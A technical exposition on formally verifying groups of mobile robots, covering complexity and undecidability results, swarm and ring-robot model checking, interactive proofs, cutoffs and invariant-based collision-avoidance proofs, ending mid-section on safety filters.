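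Requirements that refer to messages need not make checking harder. Abd Alrahman and Piterman studied robots that choose their receivers by a condition. Their early method for checking a formula about messages and receivers needed exponential memory. Their later method needs only polynomial memory, which matches the lower bound.

### What is proved and what is assumed

The common statement that no polynomial-time method can check every group of finite-memory robots follows from the problem's PSPACE-completeness only if P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, differs from PSPACE. If the two classes were equal, such a method would exist. Almost all complexity theorists expect them to differ, but as of early December 2026 nobody had proved it.

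Some lower bounds need no assumption. The row of robots turns the questions in the hierarchy theorem for memory into checking problems, so a checker that is right about every row of n robots needs memory at least proportional to n. This bound is modest, since an observer can easily have that much memory for ten small robots.

A much stronger result holds for a different question, whether A can get through the junction whatever B does. Larry Stockmeyer and Ashok Chandra proved in 1979 that deciding who can win certain two-player games takes exponential time in the worst case, even though both players see everything and take turns. Their games use Boolean variables, which could also describe robots. An observer who asks what A can achieve against an uncooperative B can therefore need exponential time, whether or not P equals PSPACE.

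Other published lower bounds relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis and have lost their support. The hypothesis held that any method for solving 3-SAT needs time exponential in the number of variables n. 3-SAT is the problem of whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of conditions, each mentioning at most three variables. In late October 2026, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) reported on their blog, *Computational Complexity*, that OpenAI had proved the hypothesis false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also refutes it, with an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. The algorithm also counts the satisfying assignments, and the result has a computer-checked proof.

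Aaronson (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly exp(n/√log n). The saving grows very slowly, because halving the exponent relative to n requires quadrupling log n, for example by going from a million variables to 10²⁴. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates from the settings in OpenAI's paper that the algorithm is just an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger input. An observer can therefore now learn nothing from a theorem that checking n robots takes exponential time if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, but nobody can check robots any faster than before.

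The refutation does not affect the other results. The PSPACE-completeness proof and the two unconditional bounds do not use the hypothesis, and an algorithm that finds or counts satisfying assignments cannot necessarily evaluate formulas that alternate between "for every" and "there is". Gumbau Mezquita calls the intractability of checking even one fixed finite system insurmountable. That is too strong, because the intractability depends on the assumption that P differs from PSPACE and applies only to the worst case.

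### When robots see only part of their surroundings

A designer may want to know whether any programs would let A and B achieve a goal together, given what each can sense. The answer depends on how much they may remember. With perfect recall, a robot can base its next action on everything it has sensed since it was switched on. Gary Peterson and John Reif showed in 1979 that questions of this kind are undecidable for teams with partial sight and perfect recall. Cătălin Dima and Ferucio Țiplea proved the same in 2011 for a standard logic for describing what groups of agents can achieve.

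The proof works by making two robots, A and B, recite a computation. They are in separate rooms and cannot communicate, and an inspector with a small fixed memory questions them.

1. Choose a Turing machine T. A configuration of T is a full description of its tape, head position and internal state at one moment.
2. The inspector can say "next" to either robot without the other noticing. At the first "next", a robot must recite T's first configuration symbol by symbol, at the second "next" T's second configuration, and so on.
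3. The inspector checks the first recitation directly and never lets A get more than one request ahead of B. If both recite at once after equally many requests, their recitations must match. If A is one ahead, A's configuration must follow from B's by one step of T. The inspector can compare them a few symbols at a time.
4. Neither robot knows which comparison is under way, so the only safe plan is to recite T's true configurations.
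5. The robots lose if they ever recite a configuration in which T has halted. They therefore have a winning plan exactly when T never halts.

The configurations can grow without limit, so the robots may need unlimited memory to recite them. If the designer allows each robot only *m* memory states, the number of possible programs is finite. If there are *o* possible observations and *a* possible actions, a robot that makes no random choices can run any of (*a*·*m*)^(*m*·*o*) programs, because each combination of memory state and observation needs an action and a new memory state. The designer can then check every pair of programs as a finite system.

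| Memory per robot, with 4 observations and 3 actions | Programs for one robot | Pairs of programs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 6,561 |
| 1 bit | 1.7 million | 2.8 × 10¹² |
| 2 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁷ | 3.4 × 10³⁴ |

Bounding the robots' memory makes the question decidable, but the answer covers only programs within that bound. If no pair of one-bit programs works, a two-bit pair still might. A designer who keeps raising the limit will eventually find a working pair if any finite amount of memory is enough, but will otherwise search forever.

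The undecidability arises only with two or more robots. For one robot with partial sight, a designer can track the set of joint states the robot cannot rule out, and a finite state space has only finitely many such sets. With two robots, A also has to allow for what B may have sensed, what B may think A has sensed, and so on without end.

### A swarm on a small grid

An early experiment shows what exhaustive checking could do for real robot software and how soon it reached its limits. In *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems* (2012), Dixon, Winfield and colleagues checked Nembrini's alpha algorithm, which is meant to keep a swarm together using only short-range radio. A robot normally drives forward. If the number of robots in range falls below a threshold, α, it turns round. Once it is back in contact, it turns in a random direction so that the swarm does not clump together.

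The researchers put two or three robots on a square grid with edges that wrap round, ranging from 5 by 5 to 8 by 8 squares. Each robot had four possible directions and two modes of movement, and could detect others in the eight surrounding squares. The researchers set α to 1 and required every robot to be in contact with another infinitely often. The results depended on how they modelled time.

| How the robots take their steps | Two robots | Three robots |
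|---|---|---|
| All at once | Requirement holds | Requirement fails |
| In a fixed order | Fails | Fails |
| Once each per round, in any order | Fails | Fails |
| In any order, with any finite number of steps in a row | Fails | Fails |

The model in the last row lets one robot take hundreds of steps while another stands still, which real robots of similar speed never do. It seems the most cautious model because real robots share no clock, but an observer who used only this model would have rejected the two-robot swarm for a fault it does not have. Dixon and colleagues concluded that simultaneous steps were the best model, because the real robots check their radio contact several times per movement and so react to a lost connection at almost the same moment.

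The failure with three robots was real, and the same kind of failure appeared in a separate simulation. In one run the checker found, two robots drive north together while the third, beside them, heads south. It loses contact after one step, turns round and follows them at the same speed, so it never catches up. The other two still have each other in range, so neither turns back. Doubling the radio range or raising α to 2 did not remove the failure. Nembrini already knew of this weakness and had corrected it in a later algorithm.

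Checking two robots that move simultaneously took less than a second, but some cases with three robots took several hours on a PC with 3 gigabytes of memory. Three robots on the 8 by 8 grid have 134 million joint states, and keeping track of whose turn it is can raise this to 2.8 billion. Experiments with the algorithm typically use 40 robots, too many for any search of this kind to cover.

Dixon and colleagues partly avoided the explosion by proving that, when robots move simultaneously, many failures on a small grid also occur on every larger one. The proof covers only failures, because a swarm that stays together on a small grid may still separate on a large one, where a stray robot cannot rejoin the others by driving off the edge. Their requirement would also be too weak for larger swarms, since four robots that split into two pairs and drove apart forever would satisfy it.

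### Robots controlled by neural networks with memory

A robot's controller may be a recurrent neural network, whose memory is a set of numbers carried from each step to the next. With 64 numbers of 32 bits each, the memory has 2²⁰⁴⁸ possible states, or about 3 × 10⁶¹⁶, which is too many to list. In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) reason about whole ranges of values instead.

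They treat the numbers as exact real numbers, which makes the state space infinite. They prove that requirements about a fixed number of steps are still decidable, but that requirements without a time limit are undecidable in general. Their method may return "unknown" for the second kind.

It first tries a quick calculation of the lowest and highest value that each number can reach. This can be too pessimistic, as one of their examples shows. A small network receives two inputs, x₁ and x₂, between 0 and 1, and keeps one number z, which starts at 0. At each step it calculates

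y₁ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), y₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), and new z = max(0, z + y₁ − y₂).

Because y₁ and y₂ depend on the same inputs, y₁ can never exceed y₂, and z always stays at 0. The quick method bounds y₁ and y₂ separately, so it allows y₁ to be 1 while y₂ is 0. Its upper bound on z therefore rises by 1 at every step and reaches 3 after three steps. If the quick method fails, a slower one writes all the steps as a single system of equations and inequalities, which keeps the connection between y₁ and y₂ and gives the exact answer.

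In one test, Hosseini and colleagues used a simulated lunar lander steered by a network whose memory was two layers of 32 numbers. They checked whether the lander's tilt would be within a given limit after a given number of steps, whatever the wind did. They compared their method with two earlier ones, from 2019 and 2023, using three tilt limits and a cut-off of 10,000 seconds.

| Steps ahead | 2019 method | 2023 method | 2025 method |
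|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7,972 to 8,649 seconds | 78 to 84 seconds | 50 to 56 seconds |
| 10 | Over 10,000 seconds | 1,392 to 2,241 seconds | 396 to 553 seconds |

They describe the gain over the 2023 method as roughly tenfold for longer periods, but in these figures it is about fourfold at ten steps.

The method proved that one controller keeps a pole balanced on a cart forever. It did so by finding an invariant, here a set of states that the system starts in and never leaves. The proof applies to a simplified model of the cart, in which straight-line pieces approximate the curves in the equations of motion.

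The researchers also tested groups of two and four agents that have to spread out over landmarks without colliding. The agents could start anywhere in a square, and the checks looked up to nine steps ahead. Checking time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps. The two requirements checked covered only whether the first agent reached a landmark and either stayed there or kept returning. The results therefore give some indication of how long it takes to check a group, but they don't show whether the agents avoid one another.

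### A small observer with a powerful helper

An observer whose computer is too small for the search could ask someone with a larger one to run it. But if that helper is the robots' manufacturer, the observer may not want to take its word. An interactive proof lets the observer check the answer without repeating the search. The helper, called the prover, may have unlimited computing power and may lie. The observer, called the verifier, has only polynomial time and a source of random numbers. They exchange messages until the verifier accepts or rejects the claim. An honest prover can get a true claim accepted, and the probability that any prover gets a false claim accepted is tiny.

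Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that the problems that have interactive proofs are exactly those in PSPACE, a result known as IP = PSPACE. Model checking is one of these problems, so a prover could in principle convince a small observer that two 64-bit robots always obey a rule, even though no one could read through all 2¹²⁸ of their joint states.

The main technique comes from Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, and checks a sum that has too many terms to add up. Suppose the manufacturer says that once a certain condition is true of the two robots, it stays true after every step. A counterexample would be a pair of joint states in which the first satisfies the condition and the second can come next but violates it. Each pair takes 256 bits to write down, so counting the counterexamples means adding up 2²⁵⁶ terms, with a 1 for each counterexample and a 0 for every other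 pair. The manufacturer is claiming that this sum is 0.

1. Both sides write a polynomial p(x₁, ..., x₂₅₆) that equals 1 if the bits describe a counterexample and 0 if they do not. They do all arithmetic modulo a prime number larger than 2²⁵⁶.
2. The prover sends a polynomial g(x₁) and says that it is the sum of p over all values of the other 255 bits.
3. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) equals the claimed total, 0.
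4. The verifier picks a random number r₁. The prover must now show, in the same way, that the sum of p(r₁, x₂, ..., x₂₅₆) over the remaining bits equals g(r₁).
5. After 256 rounds there is nothing left to add up. The verifier calculates p(r₁, ..., r₂₅₆) and compares it with the prover's last claim.

If the total is false, the prover must send a false polynomial in the first round. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so a random r₁ almost certainly leaves the prover with another false claim to defend. The same is true in later rounds, and the verifier detects the last false claim by direct calculation. If no degree exceeds 100, the prover's chance of escaping detection is at most 256 × 100 / 2²⁵⁶, or about 2 × 10⁻⁷³. Shamir extended the technique to quantified Boolean formulas, so the manufacturer does not need to find a suitable condition first.

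The verifier must keep each random number secret until the prover has sent its polynomial for that round. A prover that could predict r₁ could choose a false polynomial that agrees with the true one at r₁.

The greater difficulty is the honest prover's workload. Without some shortcut, the prover has to add up 2²⁵⁵ terms to send its first message. An interactive proof spares the observer the search, but the prover must still be able to do it. Such a proof could be useful for groups of moderate size, such as the three robots on the 10 by 10 grid, where the manufacturer can search the state space but a small device in the hospital cannot. In 2008, Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum designed interactive proofs for computations that many processors can share efficiently. Their prover does only polynomially more work than the computation itself.

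The verifier's memory can be smaller still. Cynthia Dwork and Larry Stockmeyer studied verifiers that are finite automata with coins to toss. These can move back and forth over the description of the problem, but their own memory stays the same size however long the description is. Dwork and Stockmeyer proved in 1992 that, with a prover's help, such verifiers can check the answer to any problem that a computer can solve in exponential time, which includes searching a state space. The verifier has to keep its coin tosses secret from the prover, even after using them. They proved that finite-state verifiers with public coins can check strictly less. The conversation can also be exponentially long, because the verifier can store almost nothing and depends on the prover to recite the computation. For the two 64-bit robots, that could mean receiving more than 10³⁸ steps.

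## Systems with an unknown number of robots or unknown terrain

Searching a group's state space gives an answer only for that group in that building. A manufacturer that sells one model to many hospitals doesn't know how many robots each hospital will buy or how long its corridors are, so it would like one proof that covers every number of robots or every floor plan. Computer scientists call this parameterised verification, because the number or size is left as a parameter. *Safety Analysis of Parameterized Networks with Shared Counters* (2026) mentions one obvious difficulty, that there are infinitely many systems to analyse.

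If no hospital will ever own more than ten robots, the manufacturer can in principle check every group size from one to ten. Without such a limit, checking one robot, then two, then three, and so on can reveal a violation but can't prove that groups of every size comply. Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved in 1986 that no algorithm can answer such questions in general, even though each system is finite.

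### A floor that serves as memory

The halting argument about a single robot needed unlimited memory, either in the robot or in the cloud. A robot with only a few internal states can use the floor instead, as Aminof, Murano and colleagues (2016), in *Automatic Verification of Multi-Agent Systems in Parameterised Grid-Environments*, proved for one robot on an empty square grid. They used two-counter machines, which are programs with two whole-number counters. Such a program can only add one to a counter, subtract one, or test whether a counter is zero, but its halting problem is already undecidable. The robot imitates the machine like this:

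1. It drives to the south-west corner, where both counters are zero.
2. To add one to the first counter, it moves one square east. To add one to the second, it moves one square north. It subtracts by moving back.
3. To test whether a counter is zero, it checks whether it is against the west or the south wall.
4. If it has to add one but has already reached the far wall, it gives up for good.
5. If the machine halts, the robot sounds an alarm.

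A machine that halts counts only up to some largest number, so the robot will sound the alarm on any grid that is big enough. If the machine never halts, the robot stays silent on every grid. An algorithm that could tell whether such robots stay silent on all grids would therefore solve the halting problem. Any one grid is easy to check, since a robot with 50 internal states has only 500,000 combinations of internal state and position on a 100 by 100 grid, but silence on one grid, however large, doesn't guarantee silence on larger ones.

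The robot doesn't need to measure distances to do this. In a second proof, it moves through a city of square blocks and can only feel its way to the next corner. It counts blocks instead of squares, and the question is still undecidable, even if the blocks and streets vary in width.

Aminof and colleagues found two restrictions that together make the problem decidable. The number of obstacles must have a fixed limit, although they can be any size and in any place. The robots may move only relative to other things, as in "drive east until you pass the end of that wall", never by an exact distance. Roughly speaking, these restrictions leave only the west-to-east and south-to-north order of the robots and obstacles to consider, and a fixed number of objects can be ordered in only finitely many ways. The problem is then in PSPACE, like model checking for a fixed group, even with several robots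 that can drop beacons and return to them.

One example is a security robot that must follow every wall of every building on a campus. It drops a beacon at the western edge, drives east, circles each building it meets, returns to the beacon, and then moves north to the next building. An observer can verify this program for every campus with, say, five buildings, however large the campus is. The result doesn't cover a program that contains the instruction "drive twelve metres". A less accurate positioning system wouldn't make the problem decidable, because the first undecidability proof can be adapted to a robot whose position readings have a fixed error.

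### Several robots in corridors

Building interiors are often more like a line of rooms or a branching tree than an open grid. In *Parameterised Verification of Autonomous Mobile-Agents in Static but Unknown Environments*, Rubin (2015) proved that an algorithm can check a single robot with finite memory on all lines, all rings or all trees at once. It can check, for example, whether the robot visits every place and then stops. The general method can be far too slow to use, and checking even this one task on trees takes exponential time in the worst case, whatever the method.

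With two robots, the question is undecidable even on a line. The two robots' positions can represent the east-west and north-south positions of the single robot on the grid. The proof requires only that the robots can sense when they are at the ends of the line. Rubin adds that letting robots tell each other their internal states also leads to undecidability. So does letting a single robot read and write marks at every point of a line, because the line can then serve as the tape of a Turing machine.

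Restricting what the robots can sense does not restore decidability. Aminof, Murano and colleagues show this in *Verification of Asynchronous Mobile-Robots in Partially-Known Environments*, using nine robots on a line that can sense only the ends of the line and which other robots are at the same point. The distances of two robots from a third represent the two counters of a counter machine. Four more take turns moving along the line, and when one of them meets a counter robot, this signals that the counter robot may move. Another travels with them to signal that the other counter is zero, and the last checks that all the robots started in the right place. Whether a particular robot ever halts is undecidable, even if all the robots act at the same time.

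Limiting the number of turns restores decidability. During a turn, one robot may take any number of steps while the others stand still. If the total number of turns is capped, at ten for example, an algorithm can check the robots on all lines, rings or trees, even if they can sense each other's positions and internal states from anywhere. Such a cap would suit a convoy whose robots go through a narrow passage one after another, but a hospital's robots normally switch turns without limit. The result can't be extended to grids, where the question is undecidable even for a single robot.

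Aminof and colleagues also corrected an error in Rubin's method, though the corrected version is more complicated. Rubin had described the places a robot visits as the smallest set of places in which it could complete its route, which overlooks routes with detours.

### Robots without memory on a ring

Even robots with no memory can imitate a computation. *Parameterized Verification of Algorithms for Oblivious Robots on a Ring* (Sangnier, Sznajder and colleagues, 2017) studies a fixed number of such robots on a ring with any number of positions. In each cycle, a robot looks at where the others are, computes a move, moves one position or stays put, and then forgets everything. The robots are identical, cannot communicate and do not agree on which way is clockwise.

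A robot sees only a list of distances. Suppose a ring has ten positions, with robots at positions 0, 2 and 6. The robot at 0 sees the distances 2, 4, 4 clockwise and 4, 4, 2 counterclockwise. The program is a condition on these numbers that uses only addition, comparison and remainders, such as "move towards the nearer neighbour if it is more than one position away".

Whether an algorithm can check such a program for every ring size depends on the robots' timing and on where they may start.

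| Question, for every ring size | All robots look and move together | Any subset looks and moves together | Each robot looks and moves in its own time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a violation occur, if the robots may start in any arrangement that is not itself a violation? | Decidable | Decidable | Undecidable |
| Can a violation occur from a given start? | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Can the robots reach a goal from every start? | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |

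The two decidable cases rely on the lemma that if any run leads to a collision, then a single step from some collision-free arrangement does too. Just before the first collision, the robots were in a collision-free arrangement, and since they may start in any such arrangement, they could have started in that one. An observer therefore only has to check whether, for some ring size, one step from a collision-free arrangement causes a collision.

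The program above can cause a collision, because the robots at 0 and 2 are each other's nearer neighbour and both move to position 1. Changing the condition to "more than two positions away" prevents collisions in any single step, since two robots that approach each other then start at least three positions apart and each moves only one position. The new program is therefore safe on every ring if the robots act together or in subsets.

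A solver can answer the one-step question automatically, because the question is whether a formula about whole numbers has a solution. Deciding this for such formulas is NP-complete, which puts the safety question in NP. An observer can therefore check a proposed counterexample quickly, but finding one may take exponential time.

The check is strict because it covers every starting position. Three robots spaced evenly round a ring never move under the first program, because each robot's two neighbours are equally far away. Robots that always started this way would never collide, but the check would still reject the program. Sangnier and colleagues note that designers usually intend ring programs to work from any position. The check might be too strict for a hospital whose robots always start from their charging bays, but fixing the starting positions makes the question undecidable.

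The lemma fails when each robot acts on its own schedule, because a robot may look, decide to move and then wait while the others keep acting. A run cannot start from an arrangement with such a delayed move, because every run must begin with all the robots ready to look.

The undecidability proof uses a delayed move as a kind of memory. The proof uses 42 robots, although fewer would probably do, and the distances between them represent the simulated machine's two counters and current instruction. One robot looks when the arrangement represents the start of the computation, decides to move, and waits. The others carry out the computation by moving. If the machine halts, another robot moves into the gap between itself and the waiting robot, which then makes its delayed move into the same gap. The robots can therefore collide on some ring exactly when the machine halts.

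Designers can avoid this by writing programs that tell at most one robot to move in any arrangement. A delayed move then makes no difference, because no other robot moves in the meantime. For these programs, safety is decidable whatever the timing, and an algorithm can check whether a program has this property.

### A flaw in a published protocol

In 2010 Blin and colleagues published protocols that let robots patrol a ring forever. Every robot must visit every position again and again, and no two robots may ever be at the same position or swap places. The version for three robots is meant for any ring of ten or more positions whose size is not a multiple of three. From any start without a collision, the robots first move into one of three arrangements:

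- two robots side by side, then two empty positions, then the third robot
- one empty position between the first and second robots, and two between the second and third
- two robots side by side, then three empty positions, then the third robot

Moving one robot by one position turns each of these arrangements into another, so the group can work its way round the ring.

In *Formal Verification of Mobile Robot Protocols* (2016), Bérard, Lafourcade and colleagues translated this protocol into the input language of a model checker. Two of the protocol's designers, Potop-Butucaru and Tixeuil, took part. The model checker found a run that broke the safety requirement when each robot acted in its own time. The researchers changed the rule responsible and checked the new protocol on several ring sizes. They then proved by induction that it works on every permitted ring.

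The induction was needed because the model checker could check only one ring size at a time. Bérard and colleagues also conjectured that no algorithm could check protocols of this kind for every ring size, and Sangnier and colleagues proved this a year later.

Sangnier and colleagues also tested their one-step method on the protocols of Blin and colleagues. When all robots acted together, the three-robot version was safe on every ring with more than ten positions. This is consistent with the flaw, which appeared only when robots could act on outdated views. The version for larger groups, on rings with exactly five more positions than robots, was safe for six robots, but the solver found previously unknown errors for seven, eight, nine, ten and twelve. The researchers stopped the check for eleven robots after ten minutes.

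Small cases can also suggest that a protocol works more widely than its designers proved. Bérard and colleagues checked a protocol in which robots explore a ring and then stop. Its designers had proved it correct only for more than 17 robots, and only when the number of robots and the size of the ring have no common factor. It also worked for five robots on every ring from 6 to 18 positions, as long as the starting arrangement did not repeat around the ring. The researchers conjecture that this holds for many other small groups, but they had to abandon the check of seven robots on a ring of 14 after a day. Symmetry made some cases far harder than others of similar size. Five robots have 5,533 states on a ring of nine but over five million on a ring of ten.

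### When a small group settles the question for larger ones

Checking a few small groups of robots is sometimes enough to determine whether every larger group meets a requirement. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, define a cutoff as a number c such that a group of c robots meets a requirement exactly when every larger group does. An observer who knows the cutoff only has to check groups up to that size.

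Their example is the alpha algorithm, which Dixon and colleagues had checked for two and three robots. They used a grid of 5 by 5 squares and required every robot to be in radio contact with enough others again and again, forever. The method has two stages:

1. Build an abstract model that follows one robot individually. For all the others, it records only which states are occupied, and not by how many robots. If the requirement holds in this model, it holds for every larger group.
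2. If it fails, look for a number c such that c robots can reproduce everything that matters in an abstract model that follows c − 1 robots individually. Kouvaros and Lomuscio prove that c is then a cutoff.

The second stage is needed because the abstract model also allows runs that no real group of robots could produce, so a failure in the model does not prove that real robots can fail the same way.

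The requirement failed in the abstract model, and a computer then took about nine minutes to find a cutoff of three. Two robots met the requirement, but one robot alone and groups of three did not. An inspector who had tested only a pair would have approved the algorithm. Because the cutoff is three, every larger group also fails, even though a stray robot would have more others to meet. The cutoff makes it unnecessary to check larger groups directly. Checking five robots that way took over three minutes, and the check of seven ran out of time.

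This result covers every group size but only one grid size. The model has no collision avoidance, so a thousand robots can share its 25 squares. The method doesn't always work, because some systems have no cutoff, and the search for one may then run forever.

A cutoff is different from the largest group that a checker has time to handle. In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026), each robot repeatedly checks during operation whether its possible movements could lead to a collision with another robot. By the paper's calculation, the onboard computer could handle at most 3,968 robots if it repeated the check every half second. That limit does not establish whether a larger group would be safe.

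*A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (Lomuscio and Pirovano, 2019) extended the abstract model to robots that make random choices. In its example, robots search for food and carry it back to a nest. A resting robot sets out with probability 0.5, and a searching robot finds food with probability 0.3 at each step. Once a robot finds food, it needs up to three steps to reach it. A robot that finds no food within three steps gives up. More recent research on counter abstraction includes *Parameterized Verification of Systems with Precise (0,1)-Counter Abstraction* (2024).

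They proved that, however many robots there are, the probability of delivering two units of food is at most 0.5 in fewer than six steps and at most 0.9 in fewer than ten. They could not prove a bound of 0.25 for six steps, but that bound may still hold, because the abstract model may overstate the probability.

Even a thousand robots could not do better than this, because robots in this model take turns and six steps means six actions by the whole group. Real robots would search at the same time, so a large swarm could deliver two units of food much sooner than the bound implies.

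## Robots designed so that their interactions can be proved safe

The safety of a ring program is decidable, whatever the timing, if the program lets at most one robot move in any arrangement. For robots in general, van Leeuwen and Wiedermann advised anyone who wants to verify legal or ethical conduct either to limit the programs they allow or to remove the need to check non-trivial properties. They added that ethical rules must leave no room for opposite judgements. A year later, they called for correctness by construction, which means developing a program together with a proof that it meets its requirements.

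A hospital might accept only robots whose programs check the corridor sensors in a fixed way before sending any instruction. An inspector could confirm this by reading the program. But the hospital would have to turn away harmless robots whose programs take any other form, and control software updates, since an update could introduce the kind of program it had excluded.

Clear rules help less than van Leeuwen and Wiedermann suggest. Theorem 2 already assumes an observer with a definite judgment in every case, so it applies even when the rule is clear. It would stop applying to the junction only if the hospital removed the unacceptable option. For example, the hospital could allow only the messages "wait" and "slow down", and count both as acceptable everywhere. Robot A could then never misdirect robot B, but it also couldn't tell B which corridor was clear.

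Pérez-Acle advises rule writers to require a visible action from a program, because a finite record can prove that the program took it. One such rule is "A announces its route before it first moves." This is only a substitute for the rule the hospital cares about, since A can announce its route and then block the junction.

Correctness by construction avoids such substitutes but takes more work. The *Case Study* page for KeYmaera, a family of theorem provers, describes an algorithm that gave directional force feedback in a robot for skull-base surgery. Researchers proved that the algorithm was unsafe in general and identified exactly what could go wrong. They then developed a replacement, with a machine-checked proof that it is safe for all possible inputs. Engineers who work this way must agree on precise requirements and a model of the robot's surroundings, and must revise the proof when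 either changes.

### Proofs about motion and software together

A real robot's position and speed change continuously, while its program makes decisions at separate moments. Engineers call this combination a hybrid system.

No algorithm can decide, for every hybrid system, whether it can reach a collision, partly because a continuous quantity of unlimited precision can store a number of any size. For example, a robot could record the number n by stopping 1/2ⁿ metres from a wall. Two such distances could serve as the counters of a two-counter machine, just as a robot's position on a grid can.

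An engineer can prove that a particular design is safe by finding an invariant that stays true through all of the robot's decisions and movements. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2017), Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues did this for wheeled robots that drive forward in curves among moving obstacles.

The researchers used a logic whose formulas can contain both program steps and differential equations. Their theorem prover, KeYmaera X, breaks a statement about the whole system into smaller ones until only real-number arithmetic remains, which an algorithm can decide. If the prover can't find an invariant, a person can supply one. Describing curves with sines and cosines would have made the arithmetic undecidable, so they stored the robot's direction as two extra variables and used differential equations to describe how these change.

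### How far apart two moving robots must be

Suppose A is driving straight towards B, and B may be driving straight towards A. The distance they need depends on five numbers:

- s, A's current speed
- a, A's greatest acceleration
- b, the braking that A can always achieve
- ε, the longest time between two of A's decisions
- V, B's greatest speed

Before A accelerates, it must be sure that it could still stop before meeting B, even if it cannot make another decision for ε seconds. The distance this requires has three parts:

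1. A accelerates for ε seconds. It covers εs + aε²/2 and reaches a speed of s + aε.
2. A then brakes to a stop. This takes (s + aε)/b seconds and covers (s + aε)²/(2b).
3. B approaches at speed V the whole time, covering V·(ε + (s + aε)/b).

A may accelerate only if the gap is greater than the sum of these distances:

D = εs + aε²/2 + (s + aε)²/(2b) + V·(ε + (s + aε)/b)

This is the condition that Mitsch and colleagues use, with the terms in a different order. Suppose both robots can travel at 1.5 metres per second, and A accelerates at 0.5 metres per second squared, brakes at 1 and decides every 0.2 seconds. The three parts are then 0.31, 1.28 and 2.70 metres, or 4.29 metres in total. The table shows what happens when one of these values changes.

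| Change | A's own stopping distance | Distance B could cover | Gap A needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.59 m | 2.70 m | 4.29 m |
| B cannot move | 1.59 m | 0 m | 1.59 m |
| A is driving at 0.5 m/s | 0.29 m | 1.20 m | 1.49 m |
| A decides only once a second | 3.75 m | 4.50 m | 8.25 m |
| A's brakes are half as strong | 2.87 m | 5.10 m | 7.97 m |

Mitsch and colleagues based their model on the dynamic window algorithm, an obstacle-avoidance method from 1997 that considers only stationary obstacles. The algorithm's original safety condition left out the robot's reaction time. In the example with a stationary B, that condition would require a gap of only 1.125 metres, which is 46 centimetres too short if A accelerates before its next decision.

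### Why the condition prevents collisions

At each decision, A may brake as hard as it can, stay still if it has already stopped, or accelerate if the gap is greater than D. The invariant is that whenever A is moving, the gap is greater than

s²/(2b) + V·s/b

This is the distance the two robots could close between them if A braked immediately. On a straight line, the proof goes like this:

1. A starts at rest, so the invariant holds at the start.
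2. Suppose A brakes for t seconds. It covers st − bt²/2, and B covers at most Vt. A is now slower, so the gap that the invariant requires has shrunk by exactly st − bt²/2 + Vt. The real gap has shrunk by no more than this, so the invariant still holds.
3. Suppose A accelerates for ε seconds. The gap was greater than D beforehand, and the robots have closed at most εs + aε²/2 + Vε of it. Subtracting this from D leaves exactly the gap that the invariant requires at A's new speed. If A makes its next decision sooner, the robots have closed less of the gap and A needs less distance to stop.
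4. The invariant therefore holds however many decisions A makes. Since it requires a positive gap whenever A is moving, A never touches B while A is moving.

The proof uses symbols instead of particular numbers, so it covers every robot that fits the description. To extend the proof to curved paths, Mitsch and colleagues show that each robot stays within a certain square around its earlier position. They then require the gap to exceed D in either the east–west or the north–south direction. If B is exactly diagonal to A, the straight-line distance must exceed √2 × D, which is 6.1 metres in the example.

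### What the proof assumes and who is to blame

The result depends on several assumptions about the two robots:

- B never exceeds V. Otherwise it may do almost anything, including changing direction instantly and as often as it likes between A's decisions. A further proof covers any number of other robots.
- A can detect B in any direction. If A's estimate of its own position may be wrong by 10 centimetres, the required gap grows by 10 centimetres. If its speed reading may be 0.1 metres per second too low, the gap grows by about a third of a metre.
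- A's brakes always achieve at least b. If the floor may be wet, b has to be the braking A can manage on a wet floor.
- A's program makes a decision at least every ε seconds. If it can freeze, no gap is large enough.

B can still drive into A after A has stopped. Mitsch and colleagues treat that as B's fault and call their guarantee passive safety. If both robots follow the rule, they never collide, because a collision requires at least one of them to be moving, and each keeps a positive gap while it moves. In this case, proofs about the individual robots are enough to guarantee that the pair won't collide.

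Passive safety allows A to stop where B cannot avoid hitting it. A stricter version, passive friendly safety, also requires A to leave B enough room to react and brake. If B reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes as well as A does, this adds 1.4 metres, for a total of 5.7 metres. If B then hits A, B had enough room to stop but did not use it.

The basic rule also applies equally whether A is driving towards B or away from it. With the numbers in the example, a stationary A may not start while B is within 47 centimetres, even to drive away. If both robots follow the rule and are parked side by side at that distance, neither can ever leave. Mitsch and colleagues offer another version, passive orientation safety, in which A is responsible only for the area it can see and must be able to stop within it. A robot that runs into A from behind is then at fault. This works well where lanes keep the robots'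 paths apart, but two robots with narrow fields of view could still collide if their paths cross.

Allowing for the worst that B could do requires a lot of space. Ocado's robots at Erith travelled at about 4 metres per second. If they could brake at 5 metres per second squared and received orders ten times a second, the rule would require 5.6 metres between them even when they were not accelerating. Robots that pass within millimetres of each other therefore need a proof that relies on the routes their controller has planned.

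A robot that never moves satisfies all these safety requirements, so Mitsch and colleagues also proved some liveness properties. One is that A can get through an intersection without a collision, provided B always moves at or above some minimum speed and so cannot park there. A can wait for B to pass and then accelerate. The proof shows that A can get through if it makes the right choices, but not that every program that follows the safety rule will make them.

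### Filters that replace unsafe actions

The separation condition does not depend on how A's planner chooses its actions, so a small program can enforce it on any planner. Such a filter sits between the planner and the motors:

1. The planner proposes an acceleration.
2. The filter calculates the gap that this acceleration would require.
3. If the real gap is larger, the filter passes the proposal on. If not, it makes A brake.

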